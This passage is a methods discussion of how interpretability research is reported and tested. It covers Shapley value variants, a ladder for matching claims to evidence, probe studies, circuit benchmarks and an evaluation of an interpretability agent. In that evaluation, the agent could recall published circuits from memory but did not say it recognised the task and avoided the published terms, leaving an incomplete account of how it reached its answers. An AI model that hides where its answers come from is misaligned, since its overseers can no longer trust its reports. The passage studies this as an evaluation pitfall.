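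A small example shows how much one unreported choice can matter. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data, where each is 1 half the time, and the input is (1, 1). Shapley values, a popular scoring method, give each feature its average contribution over all orders of revealing the features.

One common version of Shapley values fills in a hidden feature independently of the others. Revealing x₂ then doesn't change the expected output, so x₁ gets a score of 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. Another version fills in the hidden feature with values that are realistic given the revealed one. Revealing x₂ = 1 then implies x₁ = 1, so each feature gets 0.25. The second version gives credit to x₂, which the model never uses, much as a probe can read information that a network ignores. Readers who are told only that the researchers computed Shapley values can't tell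 which version they used.

A checklist would make that choice visible without ensuring that it was right. Authors can also fill one in without giving enough detail. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* found that 81 of 100 studies reported a correction for multiple comparisons, but 13 of those 81 didn't say which one. In 2017, a year after two journals issued guidelines on thresholds, 21 of the 270 cluster studies in Yeung's survey still didn't report their first threshold.

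The attribution checklist also doesn't cover mechanistic interpretability. A paper on ablation could follow it fully without stating what value replaced the ablated component, even though that choice is nearly the same as the choice of reference in a saliency method. Adding one line would extend the checklist to ablations.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

The ladder that Joshi and colleagues proposed in February 2026 applies to any method because it concerns the wording of the conclusion. They ask researchers to name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it. They also ask for other explanations that would fit the same evidence.

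The truth probe on Llama-3-8B is a good test case. People could draw at least four conclusions from it.

| Claim | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier can separate true from false statements at layer 12 | Association | Accuracy on new statements |
| The model's answers depend on the probe's direction | Intervention | Change the direction and measure the answers over many statements |
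| The model would have answered this one statement differently with another value along that direction | Counterfactual | Rerun the same statement with only that value changed |
| The direction is how the model represents truth | Unique explanation | Rule out other explanations that fit the same results |

The probe's 94% accuracy supports only the first claim. Supporting the second would require a removal experiment like the one on Gemma. The fourth is the hardest to support, because if the true statements in the test were also more familiar, a direction for familiarity would give the same accuracy, and removing it might change the same answers.

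Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for the third claim. Unlike a doctor, who can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, a researcher can run the same statement through a model again with one value changed. The difficulty is showing that the change altered only the model's representation of truth.

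The ladder depends on authors and reviewers applying it to each sentence, which takes more judgement than checking whether a paper used a correction. Joshi and colleagues' count of claims that can be read too strongly could serve as a baseline, like the 2008 count in brain imaging. Someone would have to repeat it in a few years to learn whether the wording had improved.

Researchers can also limit their claims before they see the results. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) cites the older warnings about probes and turns them into requirements for an experiment. It tests whether a language model's activations contain information about a path that the model doesn't choose in a simple symbolic environment. Sion registered the probe and its pass mark in advance, ran the probe once on held-out data, and reported that it had failed. The probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs right, against 19.5% for a baseline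 that used only the text and the model's choice.

Follow-up work revealed two more pitfalls. The right answer could be worked out by elimination from the path the model had chosen, so Sion built pairs of environments with the same choice but different right answers. Sion had also assumed a probe with no information would get both environments in a pair right 25% of the time, but a probe that always gives opposite answers for the two can get both right half the time by chance. Simulations exposed this error before Sion recorded the new activations. With the corrected test, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. This is only one study, but it shows that warnings about probes can change how an experiment is designed.

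### Benchmarks with known answers

Developers of a method can find its errors before anyone else uses it if they test it on a network whose mechanism they already know. For the benchmark InterpBench (2024), Rohan Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to follow chosen algorithms. During training they swapped activations between runs, as DAS does, but adjusted the network's weights instead of a map. They trained the network to give the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap, and penalised any effect on the output from components outside the intended circuit. Researchers can then score a circuit-finding method by how much of the intended circuit it recovers.

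A network trained to have a tidy mechanism may be easier to analyse than an ordinary one, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a method works on real language models. A bad score is more informative, provided that the answer key and the method assume the same kind of ablation. They did not in the earlier test that Miller and colleagues corrected.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has a public leaderboard that ranks methods on finding circuits and on locating the variables of a proposed algorithm. It tests them on ordinary language models, which are more realistic, but nobody knows for certain which algorithm these models use. One proposed variable was the carry in two-digit addition, and flexible maps can find even an impossible carry worth 3. A developer could therefore have climbed the leaderboard by using a more flexible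 map, without finding anything the model computes. Adding a few impossible variables to the benchmark and subtracting each method's score on them would remove much of this incentive.

### When AI systems run the methods

Language models now carry out some interpretability experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of circuits that human researchers had already found and asked it to work out what each one did. The agent could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and see which words an intermediate activation favoured. It proposed hypotheses, then tested and revised them, using about 14 tool calls per component. Another language model judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones.

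Across six tasks, the agent matched the published descriptions fairly well, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go did about as well. Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison. When asked about the name-completion circuit, Claude could list the heads and their roles from memory, without any experiments. During the analysis, though, it didn't mention recognising the task and usually avoided the published terms, so the researchers could easily have missed that it could recall the circuit.

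To see whether the systems used the experimental results at all, they mixed each result with a shuffled copy:

(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled.

Performance dropped substantially only when α was above 0.7, so the systems did depend on the evidence. The good performance at lower values is ambiguous, because Claude could have remembered the answer or inferred it from the remaining evidence. For example, if a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the right name, at α = 0.7 that weight shrinks to 0.27 and a random word gains 0.63. An analyst with several such results could still recover the pattern, because the right name appears every time and the random word changes.

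The published descriptions were not always right either. One head in Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", but in 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that repeated the label would have scored better than one that described the head accurately.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't use human descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured how well each grouping of heads matched the results of these swaps, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, random groups averaged −0.28, the published groups scored 0.21 and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. The test at least includes a random baseline. But weights trained for one layer may receive unfamiliar activations in another, so two heads with the same job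 could look different, for much the same reason that an ablation can mislead.

Newer models are probably better at analysing experiments, but they will also have read more of the published circuits, as well as the warnings. The study scored only the final descriptions, so it can't show whether an agent applies the warnings. An agent that ran a random baseline for every result would get no extra credit for doing so.

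Developers of an agent's tools could make some of these checks automatic. In this study, the tools returned only the measurement the agent requested. A developer could change each tool once to also return the same measurement on a randomised model, so that the agent would see the comparison in every analysis. The agent might still misread the comparison, and the developer's choice of randomisation would affect all of the agent's conclusions, much as FSL's threshold affected its users' conclusions.
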